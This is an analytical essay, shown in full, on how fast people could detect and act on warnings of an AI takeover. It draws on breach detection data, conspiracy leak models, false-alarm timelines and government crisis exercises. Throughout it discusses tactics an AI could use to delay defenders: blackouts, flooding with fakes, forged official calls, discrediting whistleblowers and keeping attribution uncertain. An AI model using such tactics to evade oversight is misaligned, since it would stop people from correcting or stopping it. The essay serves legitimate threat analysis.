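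The espionage figure is the better comparison for the covert phase because spies want to stay unnoticed, as an AI preparing a takeover would, while many criminals want money quickly and reveal themselves when they demand a ransom. The full extent of the May probing at Hugging Face also took about four months to emerge, though a single case is weak evidence. Like the table of AI incidents, Mandiant's figures leave out cases that nobody has discovered.

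Organisations detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, they learned of it from someone else. After a long delay, the evidence needed to identify the intruder may also be gone. Kutscher warns that the usual practice of keeping logs for 90 days leaves victims unable to tell how a patient intruder got in. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal arrived on day 84, so an agency that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had six days left to save the relevant ones.

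A takeover would probably require the AI to enter many organisations, which makes hiding harder. Suppose each victim has the same chance of detecting the intruder every day, independently of the others, and the median time to detection for any one victim is 122 days. The median time until the first victim notices is then about 12 days with ten victims and just over a day with a hundred.

If the victims use the same security products, their chances of noticing the operation are not independent, as with governments that rely on the same software. The first victim to notice sees only its own part of the operation. Hugging Face's discovery in July revealed nothing about the Medicare portal, but it led to the review in which OpenAI found the Medicare case. One careless copy of an AI can expose a much larger operation if somebody has records of what the other copies have done.

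### Accomplices who talk

If the AI has human accomplices, any of them may give it away. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of such leaks to test conspiracy theories, for instance that NASA faked the moon landings. Each of *N* conspirators has the same small chance *p* of revealing the secret in a given year, whether deliberately or by accident, and one leak is enough to end the plot. The chance that it has failed by year *t* is

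*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]).

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency, with 30,000 people over six years, gives a *p* of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis, gives nearly the same with 6,700 people over 25 years. A scandal over the FBI's forensic science, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 in a million.

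Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, repaired the formula for plots whose membership changes. The original version used only the current number of conspirators, so the chance that the secret had already come out could fall as they died, which is impossible. The corrected version adds up the risk over time:

*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁽ˢ⁾] d*s*).

If *N* is constant, the two versions give the same answer.

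Suppose 20 people know an AI's plan and must keep it secret for two years. The chance of a leak is about 0.02% with the lowest estimate of *p*, the yearly chance that any one person leaks the plan, and 1% with the highest. If 1,000 people know, the chance rises to 0.8% with the lowest estimate and 35% with the highest. On these figures, defenders should not count on a leak to expose a small plot.

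The estimates of *p* are very uncertain. Grimes chose numbers that favour the conspirators, counting the NSA's entire staff as knowing about PRISM, although far fewer people probably did. If only 300 knew, *p* would be a hundred times higher. Grimes also notes that small plots such as Watergate have come out quickly. But all three examples are secrets that failed, which makes leaking look more common than it is.

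The formula also gives odd results for very large plots. The expression in square brackets can never exceed 1, so even a million conspirators would have about a 37% chance of keeping their secret for a year. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, measures time in weeks instead, and finds that a plot involving about 887,000 drug company employees would have an even chance of being exposed within 11 weeks. The yearly version gives about 37 weeks for the same plot, although the choice of unit should make no difference. The two versions almost agree for a few hundred people, and an AI would have good reason to involve no more than that.

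Grimes's model counts only people who know enough to expose the deception, and an AI could keep that number small by telling most of its helpers nothing. Someone who does ordinary paid work for an ordinary-looking company cannot reveal a takeover they have never heard of. But the model leaves out discovery by outsiders such as Wiedermann-Moeller, who needed no help from an accomplice.

In the model, one leak is always enough to expose a secret, but the FBI scandal took years to come out. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed it, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 about problems in the FBI laboratory's analyses. They ignored him, and the scandal did not become public until 1998.

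## How fast a warning spreads and how far it can be slowed

Suppose one credible person or organisation has good evidence that an AI is seizing power. The warning must reach enough of the people who could stop the AI, they must believe it, and their belief must become common knowledge. Reaching the right people is not enough, as Whitehurst's letters did so and achieved nothing for years. The three steps take very different lengths of time, and some are much easier to slow than others.

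### How fast news travels on social media

The best-known measurements come from Twitter, now X. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced stories from 2006 to 2017 investigated by six fact-checking organisations. The data contain about 126,000 chains of retweets, each starting from one original tweet, in which about 3 million people shared the stories more than 4.5 million times. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that first posted the stories.

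These figures are a poor guide to the speed of an official warning. The sample includes only stories that a fact-checker chose to investigate, so it leaves out news that nobody disputed. The six-to-one ratio also compares single cascades. True stories were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades, each started by a different person posting the story independently. If hundreds of newsrooms and agencies post a warning at once, it can reach a large audience without a long chain of retweets.

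Vosoughi and his colleagues also found that false stories were more novel than true ones and drew more surprise and disgust in replies. A true warning about an AI takeover would also be novel, so it might spread more like the study's false stories than its true ones.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the data by comparing only cascades of equal size. In that comparison, false stories no longer travelled in deeper or broader chains than true ones. False stories differed in being more infectious. A difference in infectiousness can produce a much larger difference in the total number of sharers. Suppose each person who shares a true story leads 0.5 others to share it, on average. One post then produces two sharers in total, including the original poster. If the figure for a false story is 70% higher, at 0.85, one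 post produces nearly seven sharers.

In Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander argued that restraining accounts with many followers would slow true and false news equally. In an emergency, this would slow the warning as well as the lies. He preferred asking people to consider a story's accuracy before sharing it, because psychologists had found that this reduced the spread of false news but not of real news.

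X's ranking software may add to the advantage of false stories. It gives each post the score

*S* = Σ *wₖpₖ*,

where *pₖ* is the predicted chance that a user will react in a particular way and *wₖ* is the weight of that reaction. In the version that X published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that quick reactions can make up for a lack of thoughtful ones. Suppose the software expects 2% of users to reply to a careful warning, 5% to retweet it and 20% to like it. Its score is 0.42. A rumour with expected rates of 0.5%, 15% and 60% scores about 0.52 and ranks higher, with a quarter of the replies.

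Li and Gao tested this in a simulation based on tweets about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights hardly reduced the advantage of low-credibility sources and sometimes increased it. Holding posts back until the software predicted they would get enough replies and quotations worked much better. But Li and Gao judged credibility by the websites that tweets linked to, so an unknown whistleblower with a true warning could look like a low-credibility source.

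False stories also last longer. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion* reports that cascades of false rumours lasted about 150 hours on average, compared with 72 hours for true ones. Few posts about rumours correct them. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) counts 12,510 posts containing fact-checks of election rumours and 1,045,373 other posts about the same rumours, or about one fact-check for every 84 other posts. Right-leaning accounts shared corrections less readily than left-leaning ones.

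An AI that had to confuse the public for a few days could therefore expect a successful lie to last that long. But thirty officials who know one another can pass on a warning by telephone within an hour and check it with their own staff.

### Two false alarms by the minute

On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) news agency's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The timings for Hawaii come from MPR News (2018), and those for the hack come from Associated Press (2013) and ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

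| Step | Hawaii | AP |
|---|---|---|
| False message goes out | 8:07 a.m. | 1:07 p.m. |
| Someone in charge knows that it is false | 8:09 a.m. | By 1:12 p.m. |
| First public denial | 8:20 a.m., on social media | 1:12 p.m. |
| Action on the original channel | Correction to phones and broadcasters at 8:45 a.m. | Twitter suspends the account at about 1:22 p.m. |

An alert can reach people almost immediately. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) testified for the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, that most broadcasters and all four national mobile carriers passed on the false alert within seconds. The system gave them no discretion to question it. A true warning could spread just as fast if the person who had it could use such a system.

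The correction was slow even without interference, and the causes were not technical. The governor knew by 8:09 that the alert was false, so officials knew this for 36 of the 38 minutes. McGinnis says their checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, add that local officials thought they needed federal approval to cancel the alert. The governor did not repost the denial until 8:24 because he did not know his Twitter password.

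Most people seem to have believed the alert immediately. Gissing and Avci collected media interviews with 207 people who had received it. Of these, 136 said they had taken protective action, and the researchers estimated that 64 had not tried to check the alert first. The sample favours people with a story to tell, so these proportions may not hold for the whole state. Thirty-six people said they had trusted the alert because of the tension between the United States and North Korea. After the agent incidents of 2026, people might also be ready to believe a warning about an AI.

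Four people did nothing after a false warning of an attack because the sirens had not sounded. In a real attack, the same reasoning could have killed them. People who expect a warning to arrive through several channels may doubt it if one is silent. An AI might therefore create doubt by blocking a single channel that people rely on for confirmation, without stopping the warning itself.

The false AP report moved markets within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell about 143 points, or 1%, and then quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). AP had other channels that the hackers did not control. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the message never appeared on AP's news wire, which newsrooms around the world use, so an editor could see that something was wrong even before AP denied the report.

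Both alarms were also unusually easy to check. The White House could see that the president was unharmed, and a real missile would have struck Hawaii within about 15 minutes. People would have no comparable way to test a claim that a trusted AI is preparing to seize power. The two cases show how fast a message can reach people, but people would probably need longer to decide whether to believe a warning about AI takeover.

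### Cutting communications

A blackout delays the first step of a warning, which is reaching people. Governments have often tried blackouts against protesters, with mixed results. Egypt's government cut internet and mobile phone service on 28 January 2011 and did not restore the internet until 2 February. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) that the cut made the protests larger and more widespread, because it alerted people who had not been following events and forced people to meet face to face for news. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), a study of India, Jan Rydzak found that shutdowns were associated with an increase in violent protest. He suggested that riots depend less on communication than peaceful protests do.

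Evidence from recent cases is mixed. Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025. Large protests against the ban and against corruption began on 8 September, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Iran's government cut off most of the country's internet on 8 January 2026, kept the restrictions in place for weeks, and killed thousands of protesters. The protests subsided, but the killings alone could explain that.

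The protesters in these countries already knew what they were angry about and who was responsible. People who lost their connections during an AI takeover would know something was wrong, but they might suspect a technical fault, a foreign state or their own government, and would not know whom to resist. The people best placed to stop an AI are probably engineers and officials, who need to agree on precise actions. If Rydzak is right, a blackout would disrupt that kind of coordination more than it disrupts a riot.

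A communications blackout of the whole public is hard to keep up for long. It might delay the public by days but officials only by hours, because they have radios, satellite telephones and couriers. The AI would also need to keep some networks running for its own copies and its human helpers.

Panic can have some of the same effect as sabotage. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* says that congestion kept many emergency calls from connecting after the alert. A true warning sent to everyone at once could therefore block the lines officials need to organise a response.

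### Flooding people with false reports

Flooding leaves the channels open but makes the true warning harder to find and believe. Scala (2026) argues in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* that AI makes this old technique cheaper. AI can write many versions of one message in different words, so software that looks for copies misses them. It can also run accounts that comment and ask questions like ordinary users, which makes an opinion look widespread.

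In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Daniel Schroeder and colleagues expect this to go further. They describe groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, remember earlier conversations, coordinate with one another and adjust to people's reactions. Such a swarm could attack common knowledge directly. Resisters who look online to see whether others agree with them would find a crowd that disagrees, or several crowds with conflicting accounts of what has happened.

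Neither work measures how much delay a swarm would cause. Vosoughi and colleagues found that the bots of 2006 to 2017 sped up the spread of true and false news equally, but those bots were crude, so the finding is weak evidence about accounts that can hold a conversation.

Synthetic material can reach large audiences during a war. BBC Verify found that the three most-viewed fake videos of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 had together collected over 100 million views. But both governments could learn what was happening from radar, pilots and intelligence services, so the fakes probably misled onlookers more than decision-makers. An AI that ran the sensors or summarised the intelligence could mislead decision-makers much more easily than one that could only post videos.

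The delay depends on how defenders sort their messages. Suppose one true warning lies at a random place among 1,000 convincing fakes, and each message takes ten minutes to check. A team of 20 will find the warning after a little over four hours on average, or about 42 hours if there are 10,000 fakes. If the warning comes from someone the team already knows, and the team reads messages from known people first, it may find the warning within minutes. Flooding the team with fakes therefore works best against a warning from a stranger, such as a junior employee or an independent researcher.

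Scala also warns that defenders who wait to prove who is behind a campaign may get their proof only after it has had its effect. He proposes grouping related accounts, messages and timings into an "information manipulation set", a working hypothesis that they belong to one operation. Analysts then judge separately how confident they are in the hypothesis and how severe the harm would be. If confidence is low but the possible harm is great, they can begin urgent monitoring without accusing anyone. The proposal is untested, and Scala worries that officials might use it against legitimate dissent.

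### Impersonating officials

A forged order or reassurance delays belief in a warning by making people doubt who is speaking. Public forgeries tend to be exposed quickly, because the person being imitated sees them too. AP took five minutes to deny the one published in its name. In March 2022, hackers placed a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. Zelensky published his own video denying it the same day. Both denials worked because the real source was free to speak and had another channel that people trusted.

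Private forgeries can last longer. In mid-June 2025, someone used AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The State Department's warning to its diplomats was dated 3 July, more than two weeks later. The attempt apparently achieved nothing, and the stakes were far lower than in a takeover. But it reached the kind of people who would have to coordinate a response to a takeover.

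Forged calls can cause delays even after they are discovered, because ministers then have to verify real calls too. If confirming each call takes an extra 20 minutes and a decision needs six calls in a row, verification adds two hours, even if nobody believes another fake. Authenticated channels could remove most of that delay.

### Discrediting the messenger

People who receive a warning and know who sent it may still dismiss it because they distrust the sender. Buterin fears an extreme version, in which people come to see anyone who builds defences against AI as a criminal. Ruthenis similarly describes a warning turning into a partisan cause.

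*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations show that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say. An AI that can persuade people to donate may also be able to persuade some of them that a whistleblower is a crank.

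This is still quite different from temporary information dominance. Giving to charity is a small, socially approved act, whereas an official who dismisses a warning of a takeover may be risking their life. The official will also hear from colleagues who take the other side. But an AI that wants to stop a coalition from forming only has to make enough members hesitate, and it may have advised them for years.

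Officials can also discredit themselves. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, analysed 14,530 tweets from the morning of the false Hawaii alert. Before the correction, many users asked whether the threat was real. Afterwards, users began expressing distrust of the authorities, and some asked how they could trust the next alert. A few false alarms about AI, whether an AI provoked them or people raised them by mistake, could therefore make people less likely to trust a later true one.

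Unlike a blackout or a forged call, damage to a messenger's reputation has no natural end. It can begin long before the warning, during the covert phase, and last until the evidence is so strong that the messenger's character no longer matters. Whitehurst waited years for evidence that strong. A messenger can shorten the delay by getting people with different loyalties to examine the evidence and publicly vouch for it, but this also takes time.

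### Making real evidence deniable

When people know that AI can forge evidence, a guilty party can call genuine evidence a forgery. Legal scholars named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025) through survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation had more support than those who said nothing. The false claims worked when participants had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen a video of it.

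Participants answered these surveys before AI-generated video was as good as it is now, so video may no longer be such strong protection. Text may be the greater problem in an AI takeover. The evidence in the 2026 incidents was mostly logs, messages and the agents' written reasoning. Few outsiders can judge whether a log is authentic, and the suspect AI may have had access to the system that stored it.

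Denial is most effective while independent experts are still checking the evidence. OpenAI's incident report on the Hugging Face breach took until August, even though both companies were cooperating and nobody was contesting the records. If an AI or its human allies disputed every record, an examination could easily take weeks. Defenders could act before it finished, but a hesitant government would have a credible reason to wait for the results.

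General distrust also makes people less likely to believe the AI's own forgeries, as with forged military orders, but this hardly matters if the AI only needs people to do nothing.

### Whether many channels protect against confusion

Buterin's remedy, a less monolithic information ecosystem, makes it harder to silence a warning. If an AI has a 90% chance of blocking each of 20 channels, and the outcomes are independent, it has only about a 12% chance of blocking all of them. If the warning gets through on even one channel, people can copy it to others.

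Having more channels can make it harder for people to agree on a warning. Suppose two officials each follow three channels chosen at random. If there are five channels in total, they must share at least one, but if there are 20, there is a 60% chance that they share none. Even if both have received the warning, neither can assume that the other has seen the same report. Different channels may also carry different versions, giving people more to compare and argue about before they act.

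The example exaggerates the problem, because journalists and officials read one another's work and a large story soon appears nearly everywhere. A warning is also more believable when several sources confirm it independently. A multipolar information environment therefore protects best when its members have a common place to compare what they know, such as a court, a joint committee or a broadcast they all watch. Without one, Buterin's remedy could lead to 20 separate arguments instead of no discussion at all. But a common place also gives the AI an obvious target to capture or discredit.

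Like the ten governments in the earlier example, the 20 channels may not fail independently. If they all run on one provider's computers, and the AI has a 50% chance of disabling that provider, the chance that all 20 fail rises from 12% to 56%.

Many real channels share providers, so one fault can disrupt several at once. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted Snapchat, Reddit, the messaging app Signal and some British banks. On 18 November, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, interrupted both X and ChatGPT. Engineers fixed both faults within a day, but nobody was trying to stop them. Radio, landlines and printed newspapers depend less on these companies, but they also use computers and electricity.

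Buterin recognises part of this danger when he warns that governments might "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", a US data analysis company, for physical security. His hopes for information defence raise a similar problem. He says many decision-makers already consult several AIs, which should protect them if one is lying, but different AIs can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

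The models in that study were making honest errors, so the figure does not measure how often they would repeat another AI's lie. Models can also fail together because they share sources. Scala notes that an attacker can plant material in the sources that AI assistants search and summarise. Assistants from three different companies may then cite the same planted pages. An official who sees them agree could mistake this for independent confirmation, and would do better to telephone an engineer who can see what the machines are doing.

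## How long institutions take to act on a warning

After a warning reaches the right people, they still have to believe it firmly enough to act, agree on a response and carry it out. Scholars have studied delays at these steps most closely in surprise attacks, because governments caught unprepared often had good evidence that an attack was coming.

### Why warnings go unused

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 surprised the United States even though American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. Roberta Wohlstetter explained this in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) by distinguishing *signals*, the evidence that points to a danger, from *noise*, the much larger amount of evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. The signals are easy to pick out in hindsight, but before the attack they were mixed with signs that Japan would move against the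 Soviet Union or Southeast Asia, and they were spread across several offices.

Washington sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning" on 27 November 1941, but it listed targets in Southeast Asia and did not mention Hawaii. The army's commander in Hawaii thought sabotage was the most likely danger, so he parked his aircraft close together to make them easier to guard. This also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators detected the Japanese planes about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell, but the officer who took their call assumed they were American bombers due from California.

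A small calculation shows how noise weakens even a good signal. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in any given week. An attempt would produce a certain alarming report 90% of the time, but ordinary malfunctions produce the same report in 5% of weeks. The chance that a report reflects a real attempt is then

0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.8%.

Let *C* be the loss from acting on a false alarm and *L* the loss from ignoring a real attempt. Acting is worthwhile when the chance of a real attempt exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is 1,000, the threshold is 0.1% for a brief shutdown with a *C* of 1, and about 9% for a permanent shutdown with a *C* of 100. When the chance is between these thresholds, officials should order a brief shutdown but wait for better evidence before ordering a permanent one. Officials who follow this rule will order two or three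 needless brief shutdowns a year. On average, it will take about 20 years before one of their shutdowns stops a real attempt, and few officials would keep their jobs that long.

Richard Betts argues in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that the victims of sudden attacks have usually had some warning, and that the larger problem is how their leaders respond to it. Leaders take time to believe the warning and decide what it requires, and their forces then need more time to act. Earlier false alarms make leaders sceptical, and mobilising is expensive and may provoke the war they hope to avoid. They therefore tend to raise readiness in small steps that lag behind the evidence.

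Wohlstetter thought better analysis might have picked the signals out from the noise. Betts is less hopeful about this remedy because leaders can delay even when the analysis is good. An AI would have reason to add noise if Wohlstetter is right about a particular government. If Betts is right, it could leave a fairly accurate warning in circulation and concentrate on making every response look risky or premature.

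### The Yom Kippur War

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and Israel's leaders were slow at each of the stages Betts describes. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could counter Israel's air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. When signs of an attack appeared in the spring of 1973, the analysts thought war unlikely, but the army raised its readiness at considerable expense. No attack came, which made the analysts more credible and the next alarm easier to dismiss.

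On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan warned the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syria's army was in position to attack. Egypt disguised its build-up as an exercise, which fitted what Israeli analysts already believed. On 5 October, Israel put its standing forces on their highest alert but did not call up the reserves, who made up most of its army.

Before 4 a.m. the next day, a highly placed Egyptian source got word to Israel that war would begin that evening. Meir met her ministers and generals at about 8. The chief of staff wanted to mobilise fully and strike first, while the defence minister preferred a smaller call-up. By mid-morning Meir had approved a large mobilisation. She refused the strike because Israel might lose American support if it appeared to have started the war. The attack came at about 2 p.m., about four hours before the time the source had given.

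The leaders spent about half of their last ten hours deciding. Calling up everyone at 4 a.m. would have made only a limited difference, because the army's plans assumed at least 48 hours' notice to mobilise. They lost far more time in the 11 days after Hussein's warning. A short deception can therefore do great damage if it comes when a slow response has to start, even if everyone sees through it before the attack.

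Israel still won the war, though more than 2,500 of its soldiers died. Reserve units began to reach the Golan Heights that night, and within three weeks Israeli forces had pushed back the Syrians and crossed the Suez Canal. Israel could recover from its late response because neither attacker was able to secure an irreversible victory in the first two days. Defenders against an AI takeover can likewise fail to prevent the first attack and still respond before the takeover becomes irreversible.

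### Slow and fast responses

The times in the table are counted from when decision-makers, or the people in danger, could know that something was seriously wrong. They come from official reports and commonly reported chronologies, and some are approximate.

| Case | Credible warning | Action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, Taiwan | 31 December 2019, reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan | Officials start inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan | Same day |
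| Covid-19, China | As above | Lockdown of Wuhan on 23 January 2020 | 23 days |
| Covid-19, Italy | As above | Government announces a national lockdown on 9 March | 69 days |
| Covid-19, United Kingdom | As above | Government announces a national lockdown on 23 March | 83 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 8 March 2023, the bank announces a large loss and a plan to raise money | US authorities guarantee all deposits on the evening of 12 March | 4 days |
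| CrowdStrike failure | 19 July 2024, a faulty update starts crashing Windows computers | The company withdraws the update | 78 minutes |
| CrowdStrike recovery | As above | About 97% of the affected software works again by 25 July | 6 days |
| 11 September 2001, airspace | 9:03 a.m., a second plane hits the World Trade Center | Controllers clear US airspace of civilian flights by about 12:15 p.m. | Just over 3 hours |
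| 11 September 2001, Flight 93 | 9:28 a.m., hijackers seize the plane | Passengers attack the hijackers at 9:57 a.m. | 29 minutes |

Counting from 31 December 2019 makes some governments look slower than they were, because officials then knew only of a cluster of pneumonia cases. China did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January. Measured from 30 January, when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, Italy took 39 days and the United Kingdom 53. Those delays are still long, given that both governments had a public warning from a recognised authority and nobody was trying to deceive them about the danger.

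Covid-19 combined most of the things that slow a decision. Governments were unsure how dangerous the virus was, and a lockdown had enormous costs and would work only if millions of people changed their behaviour. Taiwan could begin by inspecting planes, a small step that inspectors already had the power to take. Shutting down AI systems that hospitals and banks depend on would be more like a lockdown than like inspecting a plane.

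When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the authorities already had the legal power they needed to respond. US law normally insures deposits up to $250,000, but allows the Treasury and two regulators to guarantee more if a bank's failure threatens the whole financial system. They agreed to do so over a weekend. The authorities had been far slower to act before the crisis. The Federal Reserve concluded in a review the following month that its supervisors had failed to appreciate the bank's weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough on those they did find. When the bank failed, 31 of their findings were still unresolved.

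The bank's customers acted faster than any official and withdrew $42 billion on 9 March alone. But the speed of bank runs is a poor guide to how fast people would join a resistance to an AI, because those who move first in a bank run do best by keeping their money, and those who resist first have no such advantage.

CrowdStrike knew that its own update was the cause and could withdraw it without asking anyone. But withdrawing it did not fix the 8.5 million computers that had already crashed, many of which needed a technician to restart them by hand. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Similarly, a developer might revoke a rogue AI's access within minutes and then need weeks to examine every machine the AI had accessed. The response time depends on which of these steps is enough to stop the takeover. If the AI can regain control from machines that nobody has checked yet, the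 response time includes the weeks needed to examine them.

On 11 September, a manager at the Federal Aviation Administration ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land at the nearest airport. The agency had no procedure for clearing the entire airspace, but managers had the authority to direct traffic, and controllers in Boston and New York had already stopped departures in their own regions. The order was simple enough to pass on by radio, and pilots already knew how to land. It was useful regardless of who the hijackers were or how many planes they had left.

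Flight 93's passengers had even less to work out, because relatives told them by phone that other hijackers had flown planes into buildings. The hijackers had not stopped the calls. The passengers talked it over and attacked. They had little extra to lose by resisting, as the regime-change model would predict for people who expect to die anyway. They were also close enough to see one another commit to the attack. The military had more force but was too late. According to the 9/11 Commission's report (2004), the air defence command learned of the hijacking at 10:07 a.m., four minutes after the plane had crashed.

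In all the quick responses, somebody on the spot already had the authority to act, or needed none, and could take a simple step against an obvious problem. Meeting one of these conditions can partly make up for not meeting another. The air traffic managers did not know who was attacking, but they could ground planes without knowing. In an AI takeover, the problem's being obvious would be the condition least likely to hold, so it would matter even more whether defenders had simple actions they could take before they knew the cause.

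Most of the cases in the table involved no opponent, and in the rest the opponent could not deceive at scale, so the times are best read as rough baselines to which an AI would add delay. They also come from famous events, which tend to be failures that people investigated or successes that people celebrated.

### Crisis exercises

RAND has tested how US officials might respond to an attack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

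The four groups had between 11 and 14 members, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Seven of the officials were as senior as the people they were playing. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had only one.

In the first of two turns, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power supply. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the government has established that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

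In every run, participants argued about who was behind the attack, because their response depended on the answer. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. They considered these responses mutually exclusive, since a government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

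This is the most useful result for the argument about temporary dominance, because it suggests that an AI need not convince anyone of a false story. If a response aimed at the right culprit is worth 1, one aimed at the wrong culprit is worth −1, and general precautions are worth 0.2 whoever is guilty, then a targeted response is better than precautions only when officials are more than 60% sure of the culprit. The AI therefore only has to keep their confidence in each suspect, including itself, below 60%. For example, if officials put the odds at 50% for China, 30% for a rogue AI and 20% for terrorists, they should stick to precautions.

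Whether that is enough for the AI depends on how good the precautions are. Participants in the exercise looked for precautions they would not regret, whatever the explanation turned out to be. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating the right data centres could seriously harm an AI even if nobody had yet identified it as the attacker.

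The participants doubted that they could carry out such measures quickly. They did not know which systems were most exposed, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible or what it would do to the economy. They expected to need help from companies, some of them abroad, that make and run the machines. One group pointed out that the AI in the second turn had probably compromised the telephone networks that this coordination would depend on. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

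Smith and colleagues wrote the week between the attack and its attribution into the scenario, so the exercise cannot show how long attribution would take. It also cannot show how long the decisions would take, because each meeting had to finish within two hours. Attribution of the Hugging Face break-in also took about a week, but nobody had to decide in the meantime whether to go to war.

Another set of exercises, in which the attackers were human, supports the finding about attribution. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding and Dickson, describes three games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Experts again played cabinet members, and each game featured a deadly cyberattack by a different country.

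| Attacker and target | Deaths | Confidence about the attacker | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, power grid | A few, indirectly | Very low. Two private firms disagree and the intelligence agencies have no verdict | Hesitant, with a split over whether to accuse Russia before proof |
| China, water plant in Chicago | Some, with thousands poisoned | Low, but China is also moving against Taiwan | Cautious about retaliation, with most attention on Taiwan |
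| Iran, Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | Immediate support for military strikes |

One participant described the dilemma as having to "hurry up and wait", meaning to delay while still looking forceful. The games do not isolate the effect of doubt, because the attack with the clearest culprit also killed the most people and came from the weakest opponent. Harding and Dickson acknowledge this and want to run more games that vary one factor at a time.

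A decision may also take longer to execute than the players expect. In the Russia game, the participants who knew about cyber operations told the others that they had nothing ready to use and that preparing a counterattack would take weeks. In Robot Insurgency, all four groups of players wanted to strike back at the AI, but none was sure how.

Most players in the cyberattack games said they did not care what the attacker had intended, because they had to deal with the results, whereas the Robot Insurgency players wanted to know whether the attack was an accident and what the AI was after. Their questions are reasonable, since governments have long experience with Russia, China and Iran and none with an independent AI. However, an AI can also keep people arguing about its motives, and if it stays silent, as the agents in the scenario do, officials have little evidence to settle the matter.

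The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation closer to the start of a takeover. In April 2025, participants in Washington played US agencies and foreign governments. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Further reports suggested that there had been foreign interference and that China might have achieved AGI. Peter Huang, one of the participants, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these situations. This is one person's impression, but the Robot Insurgency players also asked for a detailed response plan, which implies they knew of none.

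All these exercises put the decision-makers in one room with a shared briefing they could trust. This leaves out most of the obstacles to coordination that an AI could create, so people in a real crisis would probably do worse. On the other hand, the players had nothing at stake, had no staff to call, and were seeing the problem for the first time that day.

### What happened after OpenAI's disclosure

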